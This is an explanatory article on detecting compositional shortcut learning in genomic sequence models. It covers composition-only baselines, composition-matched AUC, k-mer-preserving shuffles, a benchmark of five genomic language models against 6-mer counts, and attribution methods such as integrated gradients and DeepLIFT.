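# Detecting shortcut learning in sequence models through feature-attribution decomposition

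## Sequence models and the shortcuts they learn from composition

A sequence model is a machine-learning model whose input is an ordered string of symbols, such as the bases of a DNA molecule, the amino acids of a protein or the words of a text. Biologists use these models to find the stretches of DNA that switch genes on, predict the effects of mutations and design new sequences. Order matters in this work because a cell responds to particular short patterns in particular places. But sequences that do a job often also differ from other sequences in crude ways, such as the proportion of their bases that are A or T, and a model can score well by learning only that difference. Its predictions are then reliable only while the crude difference and the real cause occur together. Detecting this shortcut requires working out which properties of the input a prediction depends on, and feature attribution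 is a family of methods for doing so.

### From a string of bases to a number

A neural network takes numbers as input, so a string of A, C, G and T must first be converted. The usual method, one-hot encoding, turns each base into a column of four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The promoter classifier *iPro-CSAF* encodes A as (1, 0, 0, 0) and C as (0, 1, 0, 0). A sequence of 100 bases becomes a 4-by-100 grid. The grid doesn't mark which bases form a unit, so the model has to learn this from examples.

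The output takes one of two forms. A *sequence-to-function model* returns a label or a laboratory measurement, such as how strongly a protein binds the DNA, and it learns from sequences paired with experimental results. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind as the field's workhorse. A *genomic language model* predicts hidden or upcoming bases from the bases around them, and its initial training uses real genomes without experimental results. *The DNA dialect* (Veiner and Supek, 2026) separates the two families by this difference in training.

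What a genomic language model offers as a score is the log-likelihood of a sequence. For a model that reads from left to right, this is a sum over positions:

log P(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | all bases before position i)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual base. A model trained to fill in hidden bases doesn't predict them from left to right, so researchers hide each position in turn and add up the same logarithms, which gives a *pseudo-log-likelihood*. In both cases, a higher value means that the sequence looks more like the training data, but it doesn't directly mean that the sequence works.

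Base composition alone can change this score. For example, a model might learn only that 60% of the bases in its training genome are A or T. It would then give each A or T a probability of 0.3 and each C or G a probability of 0.2, regardless of order. A 100-base sequence that is half A and T would score −140.7 (in natural logarithms), while one that is 80% A and T would score −128.5. The second scores about 12 units higher only because it contains more A and T. Longer sequences also score lower, since every extra base adds a negative term. One remedy is to average over positions instead of summing, as *Evaluating DNA Function Understanding in Genomic Language Models Using Evolutionarily Implausible Sequences* does.

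### Composition and mechanism in a bacterial promoter

A promoter is the stretch of DNA where RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, binds and starts copying. The best-studied promoters belong to the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They are a good test case because biologists know which parts matter and where those parts have to be. *Transcription Initiation by Mix and Match Elements* (Hook-Barnard and Hinton, 2007) describes how a subunit of the enzyme called σ70 recognises two six-base patterns, the −35 box (ideally TTGACA) and the −10 box (ideally TATAAT). The numbers give each box's rough distance, in bases, upstream of where copying starts. Short patterns like these, which a particular protein recognises, are called *motifs*.

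The stretch between the boxes needs no particular sequence, but its length matters. Deal, De Wannemaeker and De Mey (2024), in *Towards a rational approach to promoter engineering*, report that 44% of *E. coli* promoters have a spacer of exactly 17 bases, and that such promoters are more active than otherwise identical ones with 16 or 18. The right spacing lines up the parts of the enzyme with the boxes they bind.

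Some promoters have a third part, the UP element, a run of mostly A and T between about −40 and −60. The enzyme's α subunits bind to it, and together with a good −35 box it can raise transcription up to 330-fold, according to Deal and colleagues. Meng, Belyaeva and colleagues (2001), in *UP element-dependent transcription at the Escherichia coli rrnB P1 promoter*, moved the element along the DNA of one strong promoter. Shifting it by one full turn of the double helix, about ten bases, cut transcription sharply, and shifting it by half a turn or two turns abolished its effect. The half-turn shift did more harm than the full-turn shift, which suggests that the element has to face the right way as well as sit at the right distance.

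Almost no real promoter has both an ideal −35 box and an ideal −10 box, according to *Recent Advances in Understanding σ70-Dependent Transcription Initiation Mechanisms*, and a strong UP element can make up for a weak −35 box. So a model of promoters has to weigh these elements against each other and account for their positions, rather than just check that required sequences are present.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, turned this biology into artificial sequences of 100 bases with a fixed layout:

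| Part | Positions (counting from 0) | Sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UP element | 15–23 | AAAAAARNR (R is A or G, N is any base) |
| −35 box | 30–35 | TTGACA |
| Spacer | 36–52 | random, 17 bases |
| −10 box | 53–58 | TATAAT |
| Background | the rest | random, 55% A or T |

If we now swap the UP element with the nine bases at positions 40–48, inside the spacer, the sequence keeps the same number of each base, but the element is on the wrong side of the −35 box and no longer helps. The swap preserves the sequence's *composition*, which is what it contains regardless of position, including its base frequencies and length. But it changes a *mechanistic feature*, a feature through which the outcome comes about. Here that feature is an AT-rich stretch where the α subunits can reach it.

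Composition also includes the counts of short words. A *k-mer* is a run of k consecutive bases, and a sequence of length L contains L − k + 1 of them, so 100 bases contain 95 overlapping 6-mers. A k-mer histogram records how often each possible k-mer occurs. This makes the border between composition and mechanism less sharp than the UP element suggests, because TATAAT is itself a 6-mer. A 6-mer histogram shows whether a perfect −10 box is present, but not whether it sits 17 bases from a −35 box. Single-base frequencies don't even show whether the box is present. Any claim that a model "uses only composition" therefore needs to specify k. This overlap between composition and mechanism is also why Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, warn that a k-mer model's success doesn't prove that composition alone determines the outcome.

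### When reliance on composition is a shortcut

The term *shortcut learning* goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but dropped to guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned positions rather than shapes. Promoters present almost the reverse problem, because an element's location helps determine promoter activity and the shortcut ignores location. Cheng and Zhang tested five genomic language models and found that none reliably ranked a correctly placed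 UP element above a misplaced one. They summarized what the models had learned as "AT-rich sequences are more promoter-like".

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they fail, and the scheme also applies to DNA. A rule such as "the sequence contains a G" fails on the training data. An overfitted rule, such as one that has memorised individual training promoters, works on the training data but fails on new sequences from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data, in particular where composition no longer predicts mechanism, while the intended rule still works there. An ordinary held-out test set, which is meant to detect overfitting, therefore cannot detect a shortcut.

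Data leakage is a different fault that also inflates test scores. It occurs when test sequences overlap with training sequences or are near copies of them, so that a good score partly reflects memorization. Civale and colleagues, for example, caution that the benchmark they used may contain such overlap. A stricter split, which keeps related or neighbouring sequences on the same side, removes leakage but not a compositional shortcut, because promoters are also richer in A and T than their surroundings in the held-out part of the genome.

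Using composition is sometimes legitimate because composition can be causal. AT-rich UP-element DNA has a narrow minor groove (the smaller of the two channels of the helix), which favours binding by the α subunits, so a model that scores A and T between −40 and −60 positively reflects the mechanism. Even a feature that isn't causal can deserve some weight. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out that when two features are correlated, the statistically optimal classifier may rely partly on the less predictive one. They count only reliance beyond that optimum as bias.

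Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended rule depends on the observer, but stating what the model is for settles it. For scanning the rest of the *E. coli* genome for likely promoters, AT content is a legitimate clue and easy to compute. For designing a new promoter, it is useless or harmful, because a designer who follows it will put A and T everywhere. It also transfers poorly between species. About 49% of the bases in *E. coli* are A or T, against 59% in the human genome, so a level that is unusual in one is ordinary in the other. In practice, relying on composition is a problem if the model will have to work on sequences where composition and mechanism point to different answers.

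### Why models pick up composition first

Hermann and colleagues showed that models often don't rely on the most predictive feature. They separated two properties that earlier work had not distinguished: *predictivity*, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability*, which is how easily the model can extract the feature from the input.

Their main experiment used artificial data with two classes and two hidden features, a core feature and a shortcut. The sign of the core feature matched the class 90% of the time, and the shortcut matched it equally often or less. The researchers wrote both features into an input of 100 numbers, each along its own random direction, and made the shortcut more available by writing it more strongly. They trained networks on 3,200 examples, tested them on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, and compared their answers with those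 of an optimal classifier. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. In one such setting, where the shortcut matched the class 85% of the time and was 64 times as strong as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Linear models showed almost no bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

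These experiments used synthetic vectors, and further ones used images, so applying the result to DNA is an inference, though it seems fairly safe. Hermann and colleagues count repetition as a form of availability, and AT content is highly repetitive because each of the 100 columns carries a little of it, whereas the −10 box occupies only six. AT content is also a plain sum over the input grid, but using the distance between two boxes takes a nonlinear computation, because a model must find both boxes and then compare their positions.

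Parameter counts show the same asymmetry. There are 4ᵏ possible k-mers, so a linear model that ignores position needs 4,096 weights for 6-mers, one for each. If the weights can also depend on where the 6-mer occurs in a 100-base sequence, the model needs 4,096 × 95, or 389,120. Each weight then has less data to support it. In 10,000 random training sequences, an average 6-mer occurs about 232 times in total, but only two or three times at any given position. Pairs of 6-mers have even less data per weight, because there are nearly 17 million combinations for every possible spacing.

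This is what a learner needs when it doesn't know where to look, and it shouldn't be mistaken for the complexity of the mechanism itself. Cheng and Zhang wrote a scoring rule for their promoters with about 100 parameters, because they could specify in advance which motifs to expect and where. Neural networks fall between these two cases. Convolutional layers, common in genomics, apply the same small pattern detector at every position, which makes motifs far easier to learn. But as Geirhos and colleagues note, convolution also makes location harder to use. That would have prevented the shortcut in the stars and moons example, but it probably encourages one with promoters.

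Training itself adds to the effect. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews work in which reading-comprehension models learned a shortcut within the first few training iterations, and this shortcut then influenced which other features they explored. Geirhos and colleagues add that the most common loss function for classification (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A larger dataset does not necessarily remove the shortcut, because it usually contains the same bias. However, Du and colleagues also cite evidence that text models generalise better after more passes over the data.

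Training a genomic language model gives equal weight to every base it predicts, but most bases in regulatory DNA are background. Nagai and colleagues argue that the few bases that determine function therefore have little influence on training. A model can lower its loss much more by learning a region's base frequencies than by learning where an UP element belongs.

### What it means to decompose a prediction

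An *attribution* is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to one model output. There is typically one attribution per base in a DNA model and one per word or word fragment in a text model. To *decompose* an output is to divide it into attributions that add up to a defined total, usually the difference between the model's output for the given sequence and its output for a reference sequence.

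Suppose a model gives a promoter a score of 5 and a reference sequence a score of 1. A decomposition might assign 1.5 points of the difference to the −10 box, 1 to the −35 box, 0.5 to the UP element and 1 to the background, spread in small amounts over dozens of A's and T's. The background's share would be suspicious, since the random background of Cheng and Zhang's promoters contains nothing for the enzyme to recognise.

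The half point on the UP element is harder to interpret. The model may be responding to an AT-rich stretch in the right place, or to A and T anywhere in the sequence, and the number would be the same in both cases. Spacing is also difficult to attribute, because the distance between the boxes isn't a property of any single base. If the model raises its score only when both boxes are present, 17 bases apart, part of the effect is an *interaction*, meaning a joint effect of the features beyond what each contributes alone. Nagai and colleagues stress that a map with one additive score per base cannot represent this. Because arrangement is what distinguishes mechanism from composition, attribution needs to be combined with other tests.

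An audit for compositional shortcuts therefore starts with a simple predictor that receives only composition, to see how much of the model's accuracy it can match. The auditor then attributes individual predictions to positions and groups those contributions into composition, motifs and arrangement. To test the grouping, the auditor uses designed sequences that change one of these while holding the others fixed. The auditor then checks the attributions themselves and, if the shortcut is real and matters for the intended use, corrects the data or the training.

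## Measuring how much composition alone can predict

Before attributing any predictions, an auditor can find out how much a compositional shortcut could help a model. The auditor can train a model on composition alone, score the main model only among sequences of similar composition, or shuffle each sequence in a way that keeps its composition and see how far the main model's score falls.

Eid and colleagues developed an early general framework for such audits in the life sciences and applied it to three biomedical uses of machine learning. They found that models tend to learn mainly from biases in the data when there is too little signal. Composition checks therefore matter most on hard tasks, where a modest score can look like an achievement.

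### A model that receives only composition

A composition-only model can be as simple as a threshold on one number, such as GC content (the proportion of bases that are G or C). Richer versions use the 16 dinucleotide frequencies or a histogram of all 4,096 possible 6-mers. The classifier is usually a logistic regression or a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. It should use the same training and test sequences as the main model. Sequence length needs its own feature because researchers usually divide k-mer counts by their total, which removes most of the information about length.

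Larger k isn't always better. Civale and colleagues compared histograms on 57 DNA classification datasets, and the best k was 4 on 28 of them, 5 on 13 and 6 on 16. Auditors should choose k using only the training data, because choosing it after seeing the test scores will overstate what composition can do. When it doesn't matter which DNA strand carries the signal, it helps to count a k-mer and its reverse complement (the same stretch read from the other strand) as one feature. For 6-mers, this reduces the number of features from 4,096 to 2,080, and it improved the model on 20 of 26 datasets of this type.

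A recent RNA study shows how to read the result. The enzyme PCIF1 adds a chemical mark called m6Am to the first base of some messenger RNAs that begin with A. *TriTower-m6Am* (Xiong and Jia, 2026) predicts the marked sites from 41-base windows by combining the outputs of three neural networks. The paper tests the combined model on 320 marked and 320 unmarked sites and measures its AUC, the share of all marked–unmarked pairs in which the model gives the marked site the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

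The combined model reached an AUC of 0.776. But the marked windows also had a higher average GC content than the unmarked ones (63.8% against 55.2%), and the gap was wider in the training data. GC content alone gave an AUC of 0.676, and a dinucleotide model that ignored position gave 0.689. Composition alone therefore achieves about two thirds of the combined model's gain over chance.

This shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the networks use it. If AT content and a correctly placed motif each predicted 90% of the labels, a network could reach 90% with either, and its accuracy wouldn't show which it used. A composition-only score near chance is more conclusive, since the main model's accuracy on that dataset then can't come from the features tested. It could still come from longer k-mers or another crude property that the auditor left out.

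### Scoring within groups of equal composition

To see what the main model adds, the auditor can sort the test sequences into groups of similar composition, or strata, and compare positives with negatives only inside each group. With Pₛ positives and Nₛ negatives in group s, one way to combine the results is

AUC within groups = Σₛ PₛNₛ · AUCₛ / Σₛ PₛNₛ

This weights each group by the number of pairs it contains. A model that ranks sequences by GC content alone scores about 0.5 if the groups are narrow enough.

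RNAs that carry the m6Am mark mostly start at promoters rich in G and C. Xiong and Jia found that their model's AUC fell from 0.776 to 0.719 among sequences of equal GC content. The AUC of an earlier predictor, DTC-m6Am, fell from 0.765 to 0.708. Both fell by 0.057, which fits Xiong and Jia's explanation that the GC difference is a property of the dataset and benefits every method trained on it.

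They concluded that most of the signal is position-specific. That seems to contradict the strong score of the dinucleotide model, but AUCs don't add up. Suppose that composition and position provide two independent signals whose scores follow bell curves of equal width. The strength of each signal is then z = Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the strengths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

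- composition alone: AUC 0.689, so z = 0.493
- position-specific signal: AUC 0.719, so z = 0.580
- both together: z = √(0.493² + 0.580²) = 0.761, so AUC = 0.777

The last figure almost equals the full model's 0.776. The match is probably partly luck, since the groups equalised GC content but not dinucleotides. Still, it shows that a dataset can contain both a strong compositional cue and a strong positional one, and that subtracting one AUC from another doesn't measure how much either cue contributes.

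Even the 0.719 may partly reflect composition. Two windows with the same GC content can differ in how often C comes directly before G, and these promoters are rich in that dinucleotide. A stricter check would group sequences by the dinucleotide model's output instead of by GC content. However, finer groups contain fewer pairs of sequences, and with 640 test sequences the estimate soon becomes noisy.

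Xiong and Jia also present a test on new negatives as a control for the GC difference, but it is less convincing. They drew these negatives at random from candidate sites across human transcripts. The AUC was 0.776 with 320 negatives, 0.932 with 3,200 and 0.951 with 32,000. The ratio of negatives to positives shouldn't by itself change an AUC, so the added negatives must have been easier, as Xiong and Jia acknowledge. But random sampling doesn't match GC content, and a model that relied on composition would also reject negatives more easily if they had less G and C.

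### Length and species as cues

Length is the crudest compositional feature, but it can be the strongest. In *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae*, Piroozeh, Akerman and colleagues (2026) worked mainly on yeast but also examined human replication origins, the places where a cell starts copying its DNA. They fine-tuned DNABERT, a genomic language model, on labelled examples. In the human dataset, origins come only in certain lengths, such as 99, 199 and 299 bases, while non-origins vary much more freely in length.

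On sequences shorter than 512 bases, DNABERT reached an AUC of 0.997 and an accuracy of 99.6%. A rule that classifies any sequence whose length ends in 99 as an origin might do about as well. If the lengths of non-origins were evenly distributed, the rule would misclassify one in a hundred of them, and its accuracy would be 99.5% if the two classes were the same size.

Piroozeh and colleagues then built a second dataset by cutting pieces out of longer non-origin sequences so that their lengths matched those of the origins. Retrained on these data, DNABERT reached an AUC of 0.956 and an accuracy of 89.4%. The error rate rose from 0.4% to 10.6%, although the fall in AUC looks small. They also repeated both experiments with whole chromosomes held out for testing. The scores were similar to those from random splits, so checking for leakage this way would not have revealed the length cue.

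Matching for length leaves other differences in composition. Piroozeh and colleagues extracted patterns from the positions the retrained model weighted most, and these patterns were rich in G. They may reflect real biology, since human origins often lie in GC-rich regions, which can fold into structures associated with origins. But a GC-only model on the length-matched data would be a sensible next check before reading much into the 0.956.

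Datasets of protein interactions have a similar weakness. The positives are pairs of proteins known to bind each other, and researchers often make the negatives by pairing proteins at random. The two sides of a real binding site contribute similar numbers of amino acids, which is often not true of random pairs. *PIT-GCL* (2026), a paper on predicting such interactions, reports that a logistic regression on just five features of chain length reached an AUC of 0.8138. The scores of more elaborate methods on the same data may therefore partly reflect length.

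A further control in *PIT-GCL* keeps only the pretrained protein language model. It averages the model's output over each of the two proteins and trains a small network on the averages. This kind of control shows how much the more elaborate architecture adds. The paper also tests on length-matched negatives, but cautions that matching for length limits only one cue.

Species is one of the remaining cues. According to *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists*, the two proteins in a real pair almost always come from the same species in datasets with random negatives. Random pairing across a multi-species collection often combines proteins from different species. A network can then separate the classes by how distantly related the two species are, without learning anything about binding. A length-only model can't detect this, so a baseline for protein pairs should also include a feature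 for whether both proteins come from the same species. Drawing the negatives from within one species would remove the cue.

### Shuffling a sequence without changing its k-mers

Shuffling tests the main model more directly because it changes the order of the input but keeps its composition. An ordinary random shuffle preserves the number of each base but changes the counts of all longer words. Preserving those counts as well requires a shuffling method based on graph theory.

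Each distinct run of k − 1 bases becomes a point in a graph, and each k-mer in the sequence becomes an arrow from its first k − 1 bases to its last k − 1. The original sequence is then an Eulerian path, meaning a path that uses every arrow exactly once. Any other Eulerian path with the same start and end gives a sequence with the same k-mer counts.

For k = 2, the points are single bases. The sequence ACGATCA gives the arrows A→C, C→G, G→A, A→T, T→C and C→A. A path that starts at A but takes A→T first can spell ATCGACA, which has the same six dinucleotides in a different order.

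But a random walk can get stuck. The sequence ATCTG gives the arrows A→T, T→C, C→T and T→G, and a walk that goes from T to G before visiting C ends there with two arrows unused. Civale and colleagues avoid this with a construction that Stephen Altschul and Bruce Erickson published in 1985. For each point other than the end, the algorithm first chooses which arrow the path will take last, such that these final arrows lead from every point to the end. In the example, the last arrow out of T has to go to G. The other arrows out of each point can then come in any order.

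The choice of k determines what the test is about. In the bacterial promoters described earlier, the effect would be as follows:

| k | What the shuffle keeps | What happens to the promoter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | length and the count of each base | the −10 and −35 boxes usually break up |
| 2 | also the count of each pair of neighbouring bases | the boxes still usually break up |
| 6 | also the count of every six-base word, including TATAAT | the boxes survive, but their spacing and positions can change |

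A model whose score drops after a 2-mer shuffle but not after a 6-mer shuffle probably responds to short motifs but not to their arrangement. Attribution methods also use such shuffled sequences as references.

A high k can leave little to rearrange in a short input. The shuffle in effect swaps stretches that lie between repeated (k − 1)-mers, so a 6-mer shuffle depends on repeated 5-mers. A random sequence of 100 bases contains 96 overlapping 5-mers, and on average only four or five pairs of them match. At 70 bases the average is about two pairs, and a single matching pair usually isn't enough to permit a swap. Some sequences therefore have no alternative order, and others keep long blocks with the spacing between motifs intact. A small drop under a 6-mer shuffle is weak evidence that a model ignores arrangement, unless the auditor also reports how much the sequences changed.

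Piroozeh and colleagues trained one version of DNABERT to separate yeast origins from random stretches of the yeast genome, and it reached an AUC of 0.90. They then used the simplest shuffle, replacing the test negatives with shuffled copies of the origins, which have the same base composition. The AUC fell to 0.69. Shuffling usually destroys an origin's motifs, so a model that relied mainly on motifs should have scored well on this test. When they shuffled the origins in blocks of five bases, which keeps some local patterns, the AUC was 0.68.

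A second version of the model was trained on harder negatives, each containing a non-functional copy of the main yeast origin motif. It scored lower on its own test set, at 0.79, but reached 0.81 against both kinds of shuffled sequence. It therefore depended less on composition than the first version did.

They ran a related test on DNABERT-2, a newer model that divides DNA into fragments of varying length. When they shuffled the fragments, the model still recognised every origin it had recognised before. However, the average number of false positives rose from 21 to 39, and the overall AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75. Evidently, the presence of certain fragments was enough for the model to accept an origin, but fragment order mattered for rejecting non-origins.

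### Five genomic language models against 6-mer counts

Civale and colleagues applied these checks on a larger scale. Their 57 datasets cover tasks such as finding promoters, enhancers (DNA that raises a gene's activity, often from a distance), protein-binding sites and splice sites, where cells cut and rejoin RNA. The five models range from HyenaDNA, with 1.6 million parameters, to Evo2-1B, with a billion.

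The researchers didn't train the models any further. They took each model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that it computes internally for each position, and averaged them over the sequence, a step called mean pooling. A random forest then learned each task from this average. The competing random forest received only the 6-mer histogram. The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. For two classes it is

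MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

where TP and TN are the numbers of correctly classified positives and negatives, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives.

| Model | Datasets (of 57) where 6-mers beat the embedding | Mean change in MCC from adding the embedding to 6-mers | Datasets improved by adding it | Median share of embedding predictable from 6-mers (R²) |
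| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTv3-650M | 13 | +0.072 | 46 | 0.51 |
| Caduceus-Ph | 26 | +0.022 | 35 | 0.71 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 | −0.016 | 18 | 0.75 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 | −0.034 | 18 | 0.19 |
| Evo2-1B | 52 | −0.075 | 8 | 0.17 |

A histogram that ignores order beyond six bases did better than three of the five models on most datasets. NTv3 was the clear exception, with a mean MCC of 0.562 against 0.500 for the histogram. The result depends somewhat on the strength of the baseline. When the researchers picked the best k for each dataset after the fact, k-mer histograms beat NTv3 on 20 datasets instead of 13.

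Adding the embedding to the histogram is the more useful test, because two equally good predictors may or may not contain the same information. If prediction improves, the embedding gave this classifier something it couldn't get from the 6-mer counts. Civale and colleagues caution that the extra information might still be compositional, since a more flexible classifier could perhaps have extracted it from the same counts.

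Evo2-1B's negative values can arise even if its embeddings contain no wrong biology. Its embedding adds 1,920 columns to the existing 4,096, and each split in the forest considers only a random selection of columns, so weak features can keep useful ones from being considered. The small differences are less certain because the 6-mer scores came from earlier benchmark records and the researchers didn't refit that model on every dataset. The large differences seem reliable, since a separate run with other settings gave +0.071 for NTv3 and −0.076 for Evo2-1B.

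#### Why the unexplained part isn't simply mechanism

The last column of the table comes from an attempt to split the embeddings themselves. Let K be the table of 6-mer frequencies, with one row per sequence, and X the table of embeddings. Civale and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict X from K. This divides the embedding into two parts:

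X = X̂ + E

X̂ is the part of the embedding that a linear formula can predict from 6-mers, and E is the residual. R² measures how well the formula predicts each number in the embedding on held-out sequences. The table gives the median across datasets of the average R².

The results don't support reading X̂ as composition and E as mechanism. Evo2-1B's embedding was the least predictable from 6-mers and also the least useful, while NTv3's was intermediate in predictability and the most useful. The NTv3 residual alone scored a median of 0.002 below the plain 6-mer histogram.

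The residual E can still contain composition because the regression is linear. Suppose one number in an embedding is the square of a sequence's AT fraction, which is pure composition. For sequences with AT fractions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, it equals 0.09, 0.25 and 0.49. The best-fitting straight line leaves residuals of +0.013, −0.027 and +0.013, which go into E. E also includes noise, estimation error and order effects unrelated to the task. Conversely, X̂ can contain mechanism, such as the presence of a −10 box.

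Another result shows how much the residual depends on the fitting procedure. The researchers repeated the split with 4-mers and 5-mers added to the 6-mers. These add almost no information, because a 5-mer's count is the sum of the counts of the 6-mers that begin with it, apart from an effect at the end of the sequence. A well-defined non-compositional part should therefore have stayed nearly the same, but the median MCC of HyenaDNA's residual rose from 0.269 to 0.341, and that of Evo2-1B's fell from 0.162 to 0.102.

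#### What happened when only the order changed

The 6-mer-preserving shuffle avoids this problem, because it leaves K exactly as it was. Civale and colleagues made three shuffled versions of the data and ran them through NTv3, HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2, this time with a logistic regression as the classifier. They measured the drop in MCC twice, first with the classifier trained on the original sequences and then with one retrained on the shuffled ones:

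| Model | Mean drop, original classifier | Mean drop, retrained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NTv3-650M | 0.143 | 0.079 |
| HyenaDNA | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.024 | 0.013 |

The first drop can overstate how much useful information the original order provided, because shuffled sequences may produce embeddings unlike any in the classifier's training data. Retraining lets the classifier adjust to these embeddings, so the second drop is a better estimate. Even after retraining, NTv3 lost accuracy on 53 of 57 datasets. Its median drop was 0.039, about half the mean, so a minority of datasets account for much of the effect. NTv3's advantage over 6-mers also tended to be larger on datasets where shuffling reduced its accuracy more.

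Together with the gain of 0.072, this is good evidence that NTv3's embeddings contain useful information about order. It doesn't show what that information is, because the shuffle changes absolute positions, the spacing between motifs and any motif longer than six bases all at once. Sensitivity to order also doesn't guarantee that an embedding improves on 6-mer counts. Shuffling lowered HyenaDNA's score, but its embedding added nothing, on average, to those counts. The drops may understate how much order matters in the datasets with short sequences, because the shuffle leaves a sequence unchanged when it has no alternative order.

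#### Frozen models and averaged embeddings

All these results come from the last layer of frozen models. Fine-tuning might teach a model to use information that is hard to extract from its original embeddings. In a model trained to predict the next base, the last layer is geared towards that prediction, so an earlier layer might be more useful for recognising a promoter.

Mean pooling also limits what the test can detect. If a model marks a splice site strongly at one position in a 300-base sequence, that position gets only 1/300 of the weight in the average. Taking the maximum of each feature instead of the mean raised Evo2-1B's mean MCC from 0.245 to 0.295, and using a special summary position raised DNABERT-2's from 0.428 to 0.463, although on only 54 of the datasets. Neither change overturned the overall ranking. A low score for Evo2-1B here means that a random forest found little of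 use in its averaged last layer. A fine-tuned version would need its own test against the 6-mer histogram.

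## Splitting one prediction into contributions from each position

The checks so far measure a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. Attribution divides a single prediction among the bases of the input. The result depends at least as much on the sequence that the auditor compares the input with as on the attribution formula. Comparing the input with shuffled copies of itself can show how much of a prediction comes from composition.

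Let f be the model, x the input and r the *reference sequence*, which many papers call the baseline. An attribution method gives each position i a number aᵢ. The method has the *completeness* property if these numbers add up to the difference between the two outputs:

Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − f(r)

Completeness lets us read the numbers as shares of a total. It doesn't guarantee that the shares are sensible, since a method that gave the entire difference to the first base would also satisfy it.

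### A toy model with a known answer

Suppose a model scores ten-base sequences by a rule with one compositional part and one positional part:

f(x) = 4 × (fraction of G and C) + 3 if GATA occupies positions 3 to 6

For the input CCGATAGCGT, six of the ten bases are G or C, so the first part is 2.4. The motif is in place, so the second part is 3 and the score is 5.4.

The most direct method is *in silico mutagenesis*, which changes one base at a time and records how the output changes. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, define a position's score as the average drop in output over the three possible substitutions:

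aᵢ = f(x) − ⅓ Σ f(x with another base at position i)

In silico mutagenesis of a sequence of L bases takes 3L extra predictions, or 30 for the toy input. Changing any one base of GATA removes the full 3 points, so each of the four bases gets a score of about 3. All ten scores add up to 12.5, more than twice the output. The scores therefore show how single mutations would change the prediction, but they don't divide it among the positions.

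*Gradient times input* is much cheaper. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input number, and a network can compute all the slopes in one backward pass. Multiplying by a one-hot input keeps only the slope for the base that is present:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A slope exists only if the model also accepts fractional inputs. The toy model can accept them if its motif part is 3 times the product of the four input numbers that stand for G, A, T and A at positions 3 to 6. Each of those numbers then has a slope of 3 from the motif, and the contributions add up to 2.4 + 12 = 14.4. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists gradient times input as complete only for linear models.

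Slopes can also miss an effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Here x could be the number of copies of a motif when one copy is enough. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input assigns the motif zero, even though the output would be 0 without it. In silico mutagenesis has the same problem, called *saturation*, because removing one of the two copies doesn't change the output.

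### Methods whose contributions add up

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients* to solve this problem. The method moves in a straight line from the reference to the input and averages the slopes along the way:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the contributions add up to the difference in output and using more steps if they don't.

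For DNA, the points along the path aren't real sequences. Halfway from an A to a C, a column is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which never occurs in the training data of a model trained on one-hot columns. Prakash and colleagues found that the model's output could move further from its final value along the path before reaching it. Using more steps doesn't help with this. In their tests, 10 and 20 steps gave nearly identical results.

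*DeepLIFT*, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, avoids these in-between inputs. It runs the network on the input and on the reference, and records the difference Δ at every neuron. Each connection then gets a *multiplier*, the contribution to the later neuron divided by the earlier neuron's difference. For a linear step, the multiplier is simply the weight. For a nonlinear step from u to v, the standard Rescale rule uses Δv/Δu. Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as slopes do:

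m(x→z) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→z)

In the flat function, going from x = 0 to x = 2 changes 1 − x from 1 to −1, so the first multiplier is −1. This lowers max(0, 1 − x) from 1 to 0, a change of −1 for an input change of −2, so the second multiplier is 0.5. The final subtraction has a multiplier of −1. The product of the three is 0.5, and multiplying it by Δx = 2 gives a contribution of 1. A drawback is that the multipliers depend on how the network computes the function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but get different DeepLIFT contributions.

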